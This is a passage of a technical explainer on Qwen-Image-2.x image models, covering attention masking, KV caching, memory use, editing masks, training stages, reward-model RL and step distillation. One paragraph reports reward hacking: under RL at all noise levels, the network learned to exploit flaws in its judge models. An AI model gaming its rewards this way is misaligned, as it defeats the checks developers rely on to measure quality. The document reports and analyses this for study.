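| Reference 2 | All patches | All patches | – | – |
| Instruction | All patches | All patches | Itself and earlier tokens | – |
| Target | All patches | All patches | All tokens | All patches |

The order is an assumption based on the formula in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, which puts the source pictures before the text. If 2.1 put the instruction first, the references could draw on it, but the last column would stay the same. That column matters most for speed because it shows that only the target draws on the target.

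This seems to conflict with a Design & Reuse article on 2.1, which states that text and image tokens "attend to each other in every layer". That would mean the instruction also draws on the target. The Quadric engineers who wrote the article ran the model on a text prompt alone, and they may have meant only that both kinds of token go through the same attention layers. The architecture chapter of the 2.0 report describes one joined sequence and no mask, so mixed-granularity attention is best treated as a feature of 2.1 only.

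### When stored keys and values stay valid

The target uses only the keys and values of a reference. If these are the same at every step, the software can compute them once and keep them in a KV cache.

The reference tokens' keys and values stay the same across all 40 steps only if those tokens never attend to the noisy target. Before the first layer, a reference token depends only on the clean source latent, so it is identical at every step. In the first layer it attends only to tokens that are also constant across steps, so its output is constant too, and this holds for all 32 layers. If even one layer let it attend to the target, its vector would vary with the noise, and so would its keys and values in every later layer.

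If the instruction text draws on the target, as a literal reading of Quadric's sentence implies, the software has to recompute the text at every step, which takes little compute because the text is short. But if the references also drew on the text, changes in the target would reach them indirectly, through the text, one layer later. The order in the table prevents this because the references come before the text.

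The mask alone isn't enough, because each layer also scales its inputs by factors that depend on t. In the earlier example, the scaled number was about fifteen times smaller at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1, so a key stored at t = 0.9 would be wrong at t = 0.1. The model therefore uses the t = 0 scaling for the references at every step, which suits them because they contain no noise.

The Diffusers code for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 has a setting that does this for reference patches, so the Qwen team had the idea by December 2025. Quadric says the current timestep modulates every layer of 2.1, which is compatible with this idea as long as the timestep applies only to the target's tokens within each layer.

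With both conditions met, the transformer processes the references, text and target together at the first step, and the software caches the keys and values of the references and text from all 32 layers. From the second step on, only the target's tokens enter the transformer. Each layer computes their queries, keys and values, then updates the tokens by attending to the new and cached keys and values together. After the last step, the software deletes the cache.

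Apart from rounding, the cache doesn't change the picture the masked model produces. Other ways of speeding up a diffusion model do change it. NVIDIA's *Speed Up Image Generation with FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a model from Black Forest Labs that first processes the text, the target and any references in separate streams, then joins them through attention. NVIDIA's engineers used step caching, which reuses results from one denoising step in later ones, although the target changes slightly in between. At 2048×2048, this made the base version 1.94 times as fast and changed the picture slightly, with an LPIPS of 0.033. LPIPS is the perceptual measure also used as a training loss for VAEs, and 0 would mean no difference. Computing attention with less precise numbers made the model only 1.18 times as fast and changed the picture more, with an LPIPS of 0.086.

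The two kinds of cache could work together, because step caching saves work on the target, which a KV cache leaves untouched.

### What the one-way mask gives up

Without the mask, the tokens of a reference sofa could change as the model generates the room. If the early steps put a window on the left, the sofa's tokens could attend to it and produce values that suit light from that side. With the mask, the sofa's values are fixed before any of the room exists, so any turning, resizing or relighting of the sofa has to happen in the target's tokens.

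This is probably a modest loss. The target's queries still change at every step, so its patches can draw on the sofa's outline early and on its weave later. They can also use keys and values from 32 layers, which hold different kinds of information about the same patch. But the design alone doesn't show how much quality is lost. Measuring that would require comparing two models that differ only in the mask.

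The mask also makes the order of the pictures matter. In the table, information about the man, such as his posture, can reach the coat's tokens, but information about the coat can't reach the man's tokens. Swapping the two references could therefore change the result slightly, even with the same seed and an instruction corrected for the new order.

The causal mask also prevents words in the prompt from drawing on later words. In a standard MMDiT, "red" can draw on a later "kettle", which makes up for the text encoder letting each word draw only on earlier ones. Losing this seems unlikely to do much harm, because the vector for "kettle" already includes the colour and every image patch can draw on both words.

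If the reference images come before the instruction, their keys and values don't depend on it. The software could then cache the keys and values for ten photographs and reuse them with a new instruction or seed, which might save computation for people who try many variations.

### How much work the cache saves

A token pass is one trip of one token through all the layers. With R reference tokens, T target tokens and N steps, the totals are:

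without a cache: N · (R + T)

with a cache: R + N · T

The table applies this to a 2048×2048 target and 40 steps, assuming that guidance is off and the text is short enough to ignore. Each reference is 1024×1024 pixels unless the row gives another size. These sizes are also assumptions, because Qwen's demonstrations give only the number of inputs.

| Request | Reference tokens | Passes without cache | Passes with cache | Ratio |
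|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 4,096 | 819,200 | 659,456 | 1.2 |
| One source at 2048×2048 | 16,384 | 1,310,720 | 671,744 | 2.0 |
| Try-on with five inputs | 20,480 | 1,474,560 | 675,840 | 2.2 |
| Six portraits | 24,576 | 1,638,400 | 679,936 | 2.4 |
| Ten furnishings | 40,960 | 2,293,760 | 696,320 | 3.3 |

For the ten furnishings, the cache cuts about 2.29 million passes to 0.70 million, a ratio of about 3.3. More steps would hardly improve the ratio, which can't exceed (R + T) / T, or 3.5 in this case. With Turbo's 8 steps, the ratio falls to 2.7 because the first step, which processes all the tokens, is a larger share of the total. If 2.1 groups latent positions into 2×2 blocks, all the token counts fall to a quarter and the ratios stay the same.

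Even with caching, a step with ten references takes about twice as much arithmetic as a step with none. In each layer, a target token needs about 0.22 billion multiplications for the weight matrices, based on the estimated layer size. Attention adds about 0.13 billion when the token attends only to the target's own 16,384 tokens, and about 0.47 billion when it also attends to the ten references.

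For a text-only prompt, the cache saves only the processing of a few dozen words, so it can't be the reason Qwen-Image-2.1 is fast at ordinary text-to-image generation.

### Why memory use probably rises

For every reference token, the cache holds a key and a value from each layer. With the 32 layers and the width of 4,096 that Design & Reuse gives, and two bytes per number, that comes to

32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

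or about half a megabyte per token. For ten references the total is 21.5 gigabytes, while the transformer's own weights take about 14 gigabytes at the same precision.

This figure assumes that every attention head has its own keys and values. Quadric mentions shared sets, or grouped-query attention, only for the text encoder. The number of sets in the transformer, and whether it groups latent positions, would both change the size of the cache considerably:

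| Ten references of 1024×1024 pixels | Every head has its own set | Four heads share a set |
|---|---|---|
| One token per latent position | 21.5 GB | 5.4 GB |
| One token per 2×2 block | 5.4 GB | 1.3 GB |

A shorter sequence needs less temporary memory. Without a cache, each reference token needs temporary space at every step while it passes through a layer. The token's own vector and the two widened vectors in the feed-forward network contain 28,672 numbers in total, or about 57 kilobytes, assuming the SwiGLU sizes estimated for 2.1. The next layer can reuse that space.

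The cache frees those 57 kilobytes but takes up 524 kilobytes until the last step, or 131 kilobytes if four heads share a set. The graphics card would use less memory only if more than nine heads shared each set, the software stored the cache in fewer bytes, or the software moved the cache to the computer's ordinary memory. Moving the cache would slow every step, because each layer would have to fetch its part again.

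Caching reduces the memory needed for attention scores only in older software, which stores the full table of scores. For 57,344 tokens, that table takes 6.6 gigabytes per head, and a cache shrinks it to 1.9. Modern attention software works through the table in small pieces and never stores all of it, so caching doesn't provide this saving.

For people who run 2.1 at home, cache size may well limit how many references they can use. The RTX 3090, which Martindale gives as an example of suitable hardware, has 24 gigabytes of memory. In the worst case, a full cache for ten references would leave no room on the card for the transformer. Users could turn caching off and wait longer, or shrink the references. At 512×512 pixels each, ten references need a quarter of the memory, but a patterned fabric or a printed label may lose the detail that made the reference useful.

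Unsloth supports Qwen-Image-2.1 only for text-to-image generation, not editing, in the release its guide covers. According to 杨, developers can edit images through Qwen's paid service without installing the model.

### Circles, paint and masks

In Qwen-Image-2.1, a user can show which object to edit by circling it, painting over it or supplying a separate mask. This is useful because objects are often hard to specify in words. "Remove the cup" is ambiguous if there are five cups on the table, and "the second cup from the left, behind the jug" relies on the model to count.

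Circles in different colours allow several edits in one instruction, such as "make the jacket in the red circle green and remove the sign in the blue circle". If the picture comes before the instruction, the encoder's vectors for "red circle" can include the circle's location. Colour is the only link between a phrase and a region, so a red circle on a red carpet is a bad choice.

The idea is older than 2.1. Qwen (2025) demonstrated Qwen-Image-Edit on a piece of calligraphy in which several Chinese characters were wrong. The team drew a red box and a blue one on the picture and specified the correct character for each. The model got the rarer one, 稽, wrong, drawing 日 instead of 旨 in its lower right corner. The team then put a box around just that component and asked again. The example shows that such marks can indicate where to make a correction without ensuring that the model draws it correctly.

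A circle or painted mark becomes part of the source picture, so the model has to recognise the mark as an instruction, leave it out of the result and fill in whatever it covered. This is easy for a thin line around a cup but harder for solid paint over a face, because the paint hides features that the new face should keep.

A separate mask avoids this because it leaves the source image unchanged, and it can match an outline exactly. If the mask enters the transformer as another 1024×1024 image, it adds 4,096 tokens, which the software can cache as it does for any reference image.

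None of these marks guarantees that the rest of the picture stays the same, as long as the model only uses them as guidance. An editing program can guarantee it afterwards by combining the two versions pixel by pixel:

final = m · edited + (1 − m) · source

Here m is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Where m = 0, the original pixel is kept exactly, even if it should have changed. If the user adds a lamp, for example, its glow on the wall stops at the mask's edge. A soft edge, where m falls gradually from 1 to 0, hides a small mismatch but can't hide the absence of a shadow.

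### Faces, drift and shifted pixels

Qwen has acknowledged that its editing models change parts of an image that should stay the same. In December 2025, it listed reduced "image drift" as an improvement in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. In its October notice on 2.1, Qwen again promises better consistency for faces and products but gives no measurements.

Faces are difficult to reproduce partly because they often become smaller in the new image. In a portrait of 1024×1024 pixels, a face 500 pixels across covers almost 1,000 tokens. In a group picture made from six such portraits, the same face may be 200 pixels across and cover about 160 tokens. The model has to redraw it with fewer tokens, often at a new angle and in different light. People also notice small changes in a familiar face that they would miss in a piece of furniture.

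Repeated editing accumulates errors that even a perfect transformer couldn't prevent, because each round compresses the picture with the VAE and rebuilds it. With the VAE of 2.0, one round causes a typical error of about 5.4 on the 255-point colour scale. If the errors of successive rounds were independent, the total would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, to about 11 after four edits and 17 after ten. The real growth is probably slower, because a picture that has been through the VAE once has already lost the detail that is hardest to store. Small lettering is the most vulnerable, since an error can turn one character into another, which the next round will then preserve.

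The best remedy is to edit in fewer rounds. Putting four coloured circles in one request sends the picture through the VAE once instead of four times. When a later edit goes wrong, returning to the original picture with a fuller instruction is also better than repairing the latest version.

Resizing can also shift pixels. Unsloth lists 2400×1792 as Qwen's preset for 4:3 pictures, but a true 4:3 picture of that width would be 1,800 pixels high, so the software has to crop 8 rows or squeeze the height by 0.4%. The Diffusers code for the first Qwen-Image-Edit squeezes the picture, rounding each side to a multiple of 32. If 2.1 does the same, the centre stays in place and the top and bottom edges each move inwards by 4 pixels. This would be hard to notice in the edited picture alone, but a designer who combines it with the original through a mask would get doubled edges. Cropping the source to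 one of Qwen's presets before editing prevents this shift.

The source and target can also differ much more in size. MSRoPE counts rows from the centre, so a detail at row 20 of a 1024×1024 source belongs at row 40 of a 2048×2048 target. The model then can't copy the detail directly by position and has to match it by content or learn the change of scale. An edit that should leave most of a picture unchanged is therefore likely to work best when the source is supplied at the target's full size, even though it then takes up 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096.

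## How the Qwen-Image-2 models are trained

Qwen has disclosed very little about how it trained Qwen-Image-2.1, and it doesn't appear to have published a technical report on the model. TechNode's article on the release covers what the model can do and where to download it. The model card that Unsloth republished with its compressed copy has no section on training.

The recipe below is therefore the one for 2.0. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* covers the whole process, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, describes the last phase in more detail. Qwen must have changed at least part of this recipe for 2.1. The 2.0 report's data chapter doesn't mention transparent pictures, which 2.1 can make, and Qwen also had to train 2.1 to work with its new attention mask. It is unknown whether Qwen trained 2.1 from the weights of 2.0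 or from scratch.

### From 256 pixels to 2,048

Training for image generation uses captioned pictures, including photographs, graphic design, art and computer-made images. Training for editing uses examples that each contain one or more source pictures, an instruction and the desired result. Single-picture edits include changing a background, correcting text and restoring a damaged photograph. Edits with several pictures include moving a subject into a new scene and borrowing the style of another image.

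The team feeds in this material in six stages:

| Stage | Picture side, in pixels | Material | New filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | Captioned pictures | Broken files, resolution, duplicates, unsafe content, rotation, entropy, match with the caption, caption length |
| 2 | 256 | Adds editing examples | – |
| 3 | 512 | Adds synthetic data | – |
| 4 | 512 and 1,024 | Both tasks | Resolution, image quality, aesthetics, compression damage |
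| 5 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | Both tasks | Resolution, for the largest pictures |
| 6 | 512, 1,024 and 2,048 | A smaller, balanced selection | Earlier filters with stricter thresholds |

The entropy filter removes pictures with too little information, such as a blank page, or too much, such as pure static. To check whether a picture matches its caption, the team uses CLIP, which turns both into vectors that can be compared for similarity. The standard version of CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, so if the team used it, the filter could judge only the opening of a long caption.

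Filtering for beauty starts only at stage 4. This makes sense because an ugly snapshot of a rare tool still teaches the model what the tool looks like, and much of the ugliness is invisible at 256 pixels. Small pictures also take less compute, since a 256×256 picture is 256 tokens and a 2,048×2,048 picture is 16,384.

The six stages appear to fit into three training phases, judging by the picture sizes:

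| | Pre-training | Continual pre-training | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stages | 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 6 |
| Steps | 700,000 | 250,000 | About 10,000 |
| Picture side | 256 / 512 | 512 / 1,024 / 2,048 | 512 / 1,024 / 2,048 |
| Examples per step | 32,000 / 16,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 | 16,000 / 8,000 / 4,000 |
| Generation to editing | 9:1 | 7:3 | 7:3 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

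Each training step adjusts every parameter once, and the learning rate scales the adjustment. The rate falls to a tenth of its initial value by the last phase, so fine-tuning on hand-picked, attractive pictures can refine the model's output without undoing much of its earlier training.

Continual pre-training may well have taken more compute than pre-training, even though pre-training accounts for 700,000 of the 960,000 steps and between 11 and 22 billion examples, counting repeats. Each time the side of the picture doubles, the number of tokens per picture quadruples and the batch halves, so the tokens per step double. A step uses about 8 million image tokens at 256 pixels and 66 million at 2,048. Without counting text or source pictures, pre-training comes to between 6 and 11 trillion image tokens and continual pre-training to between 4 and 16 trillion.

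### How one set of weights learns two tasks

Generation and editing have the same training target, the difference between the noise and the clean picture. The loss for one example is

loss = ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (noise − x)‖²

where v is the network's prediction and c is the condition. For generation, c contains only the text vectors. For editing, it also contains the latent of the source picture. The formula, the layers and the output are otherwise identical, so one batch can hold both kinds of example, and the correction to each parameter is an average over all of them.

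Suppose one training example has a prompt for a red kettle in front of a wall, and another has a picture of that kettle with an instruction to make it blue. In the first, pure noise doesn't show whether the wall is light or dark, so the network's best prediction is in between. In the second, the network can reduce its error by copying the wall from the source picture. But it has to change the kettle, which requires predicting how blue enamel reflects light. It can learn that from ordinary captioned pictures.

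The argument for training generation and editing together is that captioned pictures are far easier to collect than matched pairs of pictures from before and after an edit. Generation can supply most of the visual knowledge, so editing examples mainly have to teach the model what to copy and what to change. The risk is that learning one task interferes with the other. When asked to change the color of a red kettle, a model that copies too much will leave it red, and one that changes too much will also redraw the wall.

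Changing the ratio of generation to editing from 9:1 to 7:3 triples the weight of editing in each correction. The team made the change to strengthen editing while keeping generation strong, but published no comparison with other ratios. The 9:1 ratio can't apply throughout pre-training because stage 1 contains no editing examples, so it must be either an average or the mix in stages 2 and 3.

### Four kinds of caption

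A network can only learn to follow the kinds of description it was trained on, so the team writes four kinds of caption. General captions use ordinary sentences to describe the objects, setting, spatial relations and any visible text. They vary in length and language, which prepares the model for requests ranging from five words to a full page.

Text captions are for slides, comics, posters and teaching materials, where the wording and its arrangement matter most. Knowledge captions add facts that aren't visible in the image. A general caption might describe an iron lattice tower at dusk, while a knowledge caption could add that it is the Eiffel Tower and that it opened in 1889. With only the general caption, the model would learn little from the picture about what to draw when a user asks for the tower by name.

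Structured captions are used for diagrams, which are hard to describe in sentences. For a flowchart on making tea, the caption might list the steps "boil water", "add leaves" and "wait", and record which steps each arrow connects. The network is thus given the relations it has to draw explicitly. The team reports no test of how much any of the four kinds of caption contributes.

### Sorting failures by cause

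The team also runs what it calls a data flywheel, a loop that collects the model's failures and uses them to plan the next round of training. The failures come from standard evaluations, deliberate searches for bad results, and users of the online service. An automated system attributes each failure to one of three causes.

If the model has learned the subject but tends to handle it wrongly, the system adjusts the rewards for reinforcement learning. If the model hasn't learned the subject, the system looks for more data. If the prompt was unclear, it improves the prompt enhancer. For example, if the model draws a poor astrolabe, an old astronomical instrument, the system can search the training set for similar material by comparing vectors. If it finds only a handful of astrolabes, it gathers related prompts, varies them, and builds a new set of examples. For an editing failure, it gathers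 and varies pictures and instructions instead. People review the new examples, which is the only manual step in the loop. The retrained model then goes through the same evaluations.

The system's usefulness depends largely on whether it identifies the right cause of each failure. A badly drawn astrolabe could result from too few examples, captions that never name the instrument, or an encoder that represents the word poorly. More pictures would fix only the first problem. The 2.0 report gives no figures for how often the system identifies the wrong cause or how many failures it has repaired.

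### Five models that judge pictures

Training on captioned pictures teaches a network to imitate its data, including mediocre pictures. Reinforcement learning instead scores pictures the network generates and makes high-scoring results more likely. In the training of Qwen-Image-2.0, five reward models score the pictures.

Three reward models score pictures generated from text. The first scores how well the picture matches the prompt, checking for the right objects in the right number before their attributes, positions and poses. A picture that fails on objects gets a low score even if the rest is right. The second scores aesthetics, including composition, lighting and texture. The third scores portraits and checks for wrong finger counts, distorted features and unrealistic skin. It also rewards "facial attractiveness", so the taste of the people who rated its training pictures probably affects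 the faces the image model draws when a prompt doesn't describe them.

The other two score edits, one on whether the model carried out the instruction and the other on whether everything else kept its shape and identity. Xu and colleagues found that general consistency scoring missed small changes to faces, so they added a separate network that compares the identity of the face before and after the edit.

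Most of these judges are Qwen vision-language models trained further on human ratings from 1 to 5. A judge assigns a probability to each rating, and the reward is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. For example, if a judge assigns 10% to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the reward is 4.2.

The team also tried training a judge on pairs of pictures in which people marked only the better one. In the examples shown, the judge trained on absolute ratings led to finer texture and fewer flaws. The explanation is that a rating records how good a picture is, not only which of two is better. But the raters also followed different instructions in the two cases, so the format may not be the whole reason.

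### Scoring a picture against its group

A reward of 4.2 means little by itself, because some prompts are harder than others. GRPO, the training method, therefore generates a group of pictures from one prompt and compares each with the group's average. With several rewards, the advantage of picture i is

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (R_k,i − μ_k) / σ_k

R_k,i is the score from reward model k, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of that score within the group, and the weights w_k add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for four invented pictures of the red kettle, with a weight of 0.6 on prompt match and 0.4 on aesthetics.

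| Picture | Prompt match | Aesthetics | Match, normalised | Aesthetics, normalised | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 3 | 3.6 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| D | 3 | 3.2 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |

Training pushes the network strongly towards B and away from D. Dividing by σ keeps the prompt-match scores from dominating just because they are further apart. But it also means that a gap of 0.4 in aesthetics, which might only reflect the judge's inconsistency, counts as two standard deviations, the same as a gap of 2 in prompt match. To reduce this problem, the team first generates a group of pictures for every candidate prompt and drops the prompts whose best and worst pictures score nearly the same.

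Turning an advantage into a correction is harder for a diffusion model than for a language model. A language model picks each word at random from known probabilities, so training can raise the probability of the words in a good answer. A diffusion sampler usually follows a fixed path from its starting noise, with no probabilities along the way. Xu and colleagues describe two solutions. Flow-GRPO makes each step a random draw by adding fresh noise. DiffusionNFT adds noise to the finished pictures and trains on them much as in pre-training, but with a sign that depends on the advantage. Their sampler takes 40 steps without added noise, which suggests that they used DiffusionNFT.

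In its simplest form, for one picture taken alone, DiffusionNFT's loss is smallest when the new prediction is

v_new = v_old + (A / A_max) · (v_picture − v_old)

where v_picture is the value that leads back to the finished picture and A_max is a cap on the advantage. Suppose the cap is 2 and the network predicts −1.0 at some position. If the value for picture B is −1.2, its advantage of 1 moves the prediction halfway there, to −1.1. If the value for picture D is −0.6, its advantage of −1 moves the prediction the same fraction in the opposite direction, to −1.2. A further penalty holds the network close to the version that came out of fine-tuning.

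When the team applied this at all 40 noise levels, the network learned within a few rounds to exploit flaws in the judges, a problem known as reward hacking, and the pictures got worse. The team now uses only some of the levels, mostly those with a lot of noise, where the layout takes shape. This makes it harder for the network to exploit the judges through surface texture.

### Why guidance helps make samples but stays out of the objective

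The 2.0 team uses classifier-free guidance when generating the images that the judges score, but not when updating the network. Xu and colleagues tried two other arrangements first.

With guidance in both places, training became unstable and the pictures eventually became incoherent. The guidance formula may explain this. At a strength of 4, the guided prediction equals 4 times the prompted prediction minus 3 times the unprompted one, so an error of 0.1 in the prompted prediction becomes 0.4. Training could also raise the score by making the unprompted prediction worse. Leaving out the unprompted prediction removes both problems and saves a pass through the network.

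When guidance was used in neither place, the rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its knowledge of artistic styles and the faces of well-known people. The base model needs guidance to show everything it has learned, so unguided samples contained little of this knowledge for training to reinforce. The failure also revealed a weakness in the rewards, since none of them reflected the lost knowledge.

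The mixed arrangement kept training stable and preserved these abilities. The evidence for all three results is example pictures, but it is hard to create the appearance of a complete collapse just by choosing which pictures to show.

### How much reinforcement learning improves the pictures

The 2.0 report shows the benefit only through selected pairs of pictures. The later report has scores:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
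|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Bench, overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |
| – Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| – Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| – Match with the prompt | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| – Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| – Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
| Arena rating, generation | 1115 | 1193 | 78 |
| Arena rating, editing | 1256 | 1349 | 93 |

The arena ratings are the better evidence because they come from users who choose between two pictures without knowing which model made them. In the usual Elo formula, a model that leads by d points is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. The new version should therefore beat the old one about 61% of the time in generation and 63% in editing, which is a clear improvement.

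Qwen-Image-Bench is Qwen's own test, and its judge is an AI model trained on artists' ratings. Reward models trained in a similar way may share the judge's errors, so part of the gain may come from a better fit to such judges. There is some evidence against this, since the gain is smallest in aesthetics, which has its own reward model, and largest in creative generation, which has none.

### Whether the two tasks help or hinder each other

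For reinforcement learning, Qwen stopped training generation and editing together. Xu and colleagues warn that a model optimised for one task may get worse at the other, so they train a specialist for each from the same base model and then merge the two. This separation is the clearest sign that the tasks conflict, though no experiment in the 2.0 report compares joint training with separate training.

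On-policy distillation merges the specialists into another copy of the base model, called the student. The student makes a picture in its usual series of steps. At each step, the student and the relevant specialist make predictions for the same noisy latent, and training reduces the squared difference between them. Because the student works from its own imperfect latents, it learns to recover from its own mistakes. Unlike the distillation used to make Turbo, this method doesn't reduce the number of steps.

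The specialists use guidance in this stage and the student doesn't, so the student learns to produce guided predictions in a single pass. If 2.1 went through the same stage, that would explain why Unsloth's Diffusers recipe for it turns guidance off.

The team compared the merged model with one trained on both sets of rewards at once. The mixed version improved on the base model, but it followed complicated instructions less fully than the merged model and preserved faces less well. This comparison, too, consists of selected pictures, and the scores in the main text cover only the base and merged models. *WeLM-Image* (2026), which describes a generation and editing model with 31.7 billion stored parameters, also splits reinforcement learning into two branches because the two tasks have different standards of quality.

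Generation and editing can conflict in reinforcement learning because their rewards depend on different things. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) explains that a generation reward depends only on the picture and the prompt, whereas an editing reward also depends on the source picture. For example, smoothing the skin in a dull portrait could raise an aesthetic score but lower a consistency score. In pre-training, both tasks share one loss and have a true picture as the target, so a conflict in reinforcement learning is weak evidence about whether the 9:1 and 7:3 mixtures did any harm earlier.

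*HiUni* (2026), an outside comparison, tests editing in two sets of eleven categories. Qwen-Image-2.1 averages 6.73 and 6.92, behind the 7.19 and 7.17 of Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an older model that only edits. Most of the gap comes from a single category, in which 2.1 scores 4.29 and 5.31 and the older model scores 7.48 and 7.34. Over the other ten, 2.1 averages 6.98 against the older model's 7.16 in the first set, and 7.09 against 7.16 in the second.

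The older model also has a transformer nearly three times as large, and it descends from the first Qwen-Image, which was trained on both generation and editing. So neither model was trained on editing alone. A proper test would compare three models of the same size, one trained on generation, one on editing and one on both. The joint model would need as many editing examples as the editing model, because otherwise it could do worse at editing just from having seen fewer of them.

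## Running the model: steps, memory and licence

The transformer is the only part that runs at every denoising step, so it accounts for most of the time a picture takes:

time = encoder + steps × passes per step × time per pass + decoder

Turbo, released on 9 October 2026, takes 8 steps instead of 40. Its architecture is unchanged, according to gen-ai.news, so each pass should take as long as in the standard model, and the passes together should take a fifth of the time. The total time falls a little less, because encoding and decoding take as long as before. If a pass took one second, and the encoder and decoder together took two, a picture would take 42 seconds with the standard model and 10 with Turbo.

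Guidance doubles the number of transformer passes per step. Unsloth's 20-step recipe for stable-diffusion.cpp uses guidance, so it needs 40 passes and saves no transformer time over the 40-step Diffusers recipe, which runs without guidance.

Unsloth recommends starting with a single 1024×1024-pixel image. Using fewer steps makes generation faster but does little to stop a graphics card from running out of memory, since each step reuses the memory of the previous one.

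### Why a model needs training to take fewer steps

Users can set the standard model to four steps, but each step is then large and relies on a prediction that is still an average of possible pictures. If a wall is light (0.8) in half of the training pictures and dark (−0.8) in the rest, a network that makes the best possible predictions and starts from −0.1 reaches −0.80 in 40 steps, but only −0.44, a grey, in four.

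Distillation trains a student network to make good pictures in a few steps, using the slow model as its teacher. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* uses Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD) to cut the number of steps from 40 to 4. DMD trains the student to produce pictures that, as a group, have the same statistics as the teacher's, without having to produce the same picture from the same noise. Some other methods make the student imitate the teacher's path from noise to picture. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Flash*, warn that this can pass on the errors of the teacher's sampler and constrain the student too tightly.

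To compare the two groups, DMD uses scores. The score of a noisy picture x_t is the direction of change that raises its probability fastest:

s(x_t, t, c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | c)

Here c is the condition, such as a prompt. A diffusion model can supply the score without extra training, because the score follows from the model's guess at the clean picture, x̂:

s = ((1 − t) · x̂ − x_t) / t²

One round of training then goes as follows:

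1. The student turns random noise and a prompt into a picture, x_θ, where θ stands for the student's parameters.
2. The software mixes fresh noise ξ into that picture: x_t = (1 − t) · x_θ + t · ξ.
3. The frozen teacher computes the "real" score, s_real, which points towards pictures the teacher would make.
4. An auxiliary network computes the "fake" score, s_fake, which points towards pictures the student currently makes. It learns this by ordinary flow matching on the student's output.
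5. The difference between the scores determines how the student's parameters change.

The gradient for the last step is

∇_θ ℓ = E[(s_fake(x_t, t, c) − s_real(x_t, t, c)) · ∇_θ x_θ]

E is the average over prompts, random draws and noise levels, and ∇_θ x_θ describes how the picture changes when each parameter changes slightly. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the picture moves in the direction of s_real − s_fake.

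Suppose the student makes every wall grey, with a value of 0.2. With t = 0.25 and a noise draw of 0.2, the mixture is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. The auxiliary network, trained only on grey walls, predicts 0.2, which gives a fake score of −0.8. The teacher predicts 0.77, because a light wall is by far the more likely source of that mixture, and its score is about 6. The difference is −0.8 − 6 = −6.8, so training raises the student's 0.2 towards the value of a light wall.

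The fake score matters most when the student's pictures are good but too alike. Suppose the student made every wall light. The teacher could have made any of these pictures, so following its score alone would mostly keep the walls light. At t = 0.75 with a noise draw of 0, the mixture is again 0.2. The auxiliary network predicts 0.8, which gives a score of 0. The teacher predicts only 0.06, because a dark wall is nearly as likely at this noise level, and this gives a score of −0.33. Training now pushes the value down, so some of the student's walls can turn dark.

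The push disappears when the two scores agree at every noise level, but in practice the student may still end up with less variety than its teacher. Wu and colleagues give the objective as a reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is high when the student makes pictures the teacher rarely would, but is much less sensitive to pictures the teacher would make and the student never does.

Training needs three transformers at once, which is expensive. The user downloads only the student.

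Qwen doesn't appear to have said whether it made Turbo with DMD. gen-ai.news attributes Turbo's speed to "step distillation", a general term that covers DMD and other methods. DMD is the most likely method because the same team used it for 2.0 a few months earlier.

### What fewer steps cost in quality

The 2.0 report compares the four-step student with a 40-step model only through selected pictures. Wu and colleagues later distilled 2.0 into a four-step model called Qwen-Image-Flash and had two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, score its pictures for 1,800 prompts. Each cell gives Gemini's score and then GPT's, and higher is better.

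| Version of 2.0 | Passes | Landscapes | Portraits | Text-heavy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80 | 3.52 / 4.24 | 3.64 / 4.30 | 3.08 / 3.73 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80 | 3.98 / 4.34 | 3.82 / 4.47 | 3.41 / 3.88 |
| Four-step student | 4 | 3.88 / 4.30 | 3.81 / 4.41 | 3.00 / 3.75 |

The 80 passes are presumably 40 steps with guidance, so the student does a twentieth of the computation. It stays close to the better teacher on landscapes and portraits. Both judges' scores drop most on text-heavy pictures, by 0.41 for Gemini and 0.13 for GPT. This drop matters because Qwen promotes the model family for posters and slides.

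More training on text doesn't fix this. The team distilled the model on 20,000 prompts from a single category at a time, and the student trained only on text-heavy prompts was the worst at text. Gemini scored its text at 1.97, against 3.12 for a student trained only on portraits. The paper doesn't establish why. Dense lettering may be so hard to produce in four steps that the student's early, garbled attempts give it little useful direction.

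When the team used the model trained with reinforcement learning as the only teacher, the student improved at first and then produced distorted pictures. The student in the table learns its first three steps from the base model and its last step from an equal blend of the base and reinforcement-learning models. This makes sense if the early steps mainly set the layout, for which the base model is a more reliable teacher, and reinforcement learning mainly improved the pictures' finish.

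These results are for 2.0 at four steps. Turbo uses eight, so it should lose less quality if Qwen trained it in a similar way, but there seem to be no published scores comparing it with the standard 2.1. People who make pictures with a lot of small text can compare the two by running the same prompt and seed in both.

NVIDIA also uses the name Qwen-Image-Flash, but for a different model. ComfyUI Wiki's *Nvidia Qwen-Image-Flash* (2026) describes it as a four-step version of the first Qwen-Image, with a 20.43-billion-parameter transformer. NVIDIA made it with DMD2, an improved form of the same method.

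### How much memory the parts need

In bfloat16, the format in Qwen's sample code, each parameter takes two bytes. The sum for 2.1, with the VAE's size borrowed from 2.0, is:

14 GB (transformer) + 16 GB (encoder) + 0.7 GB (VAE) ≈ 31 GB

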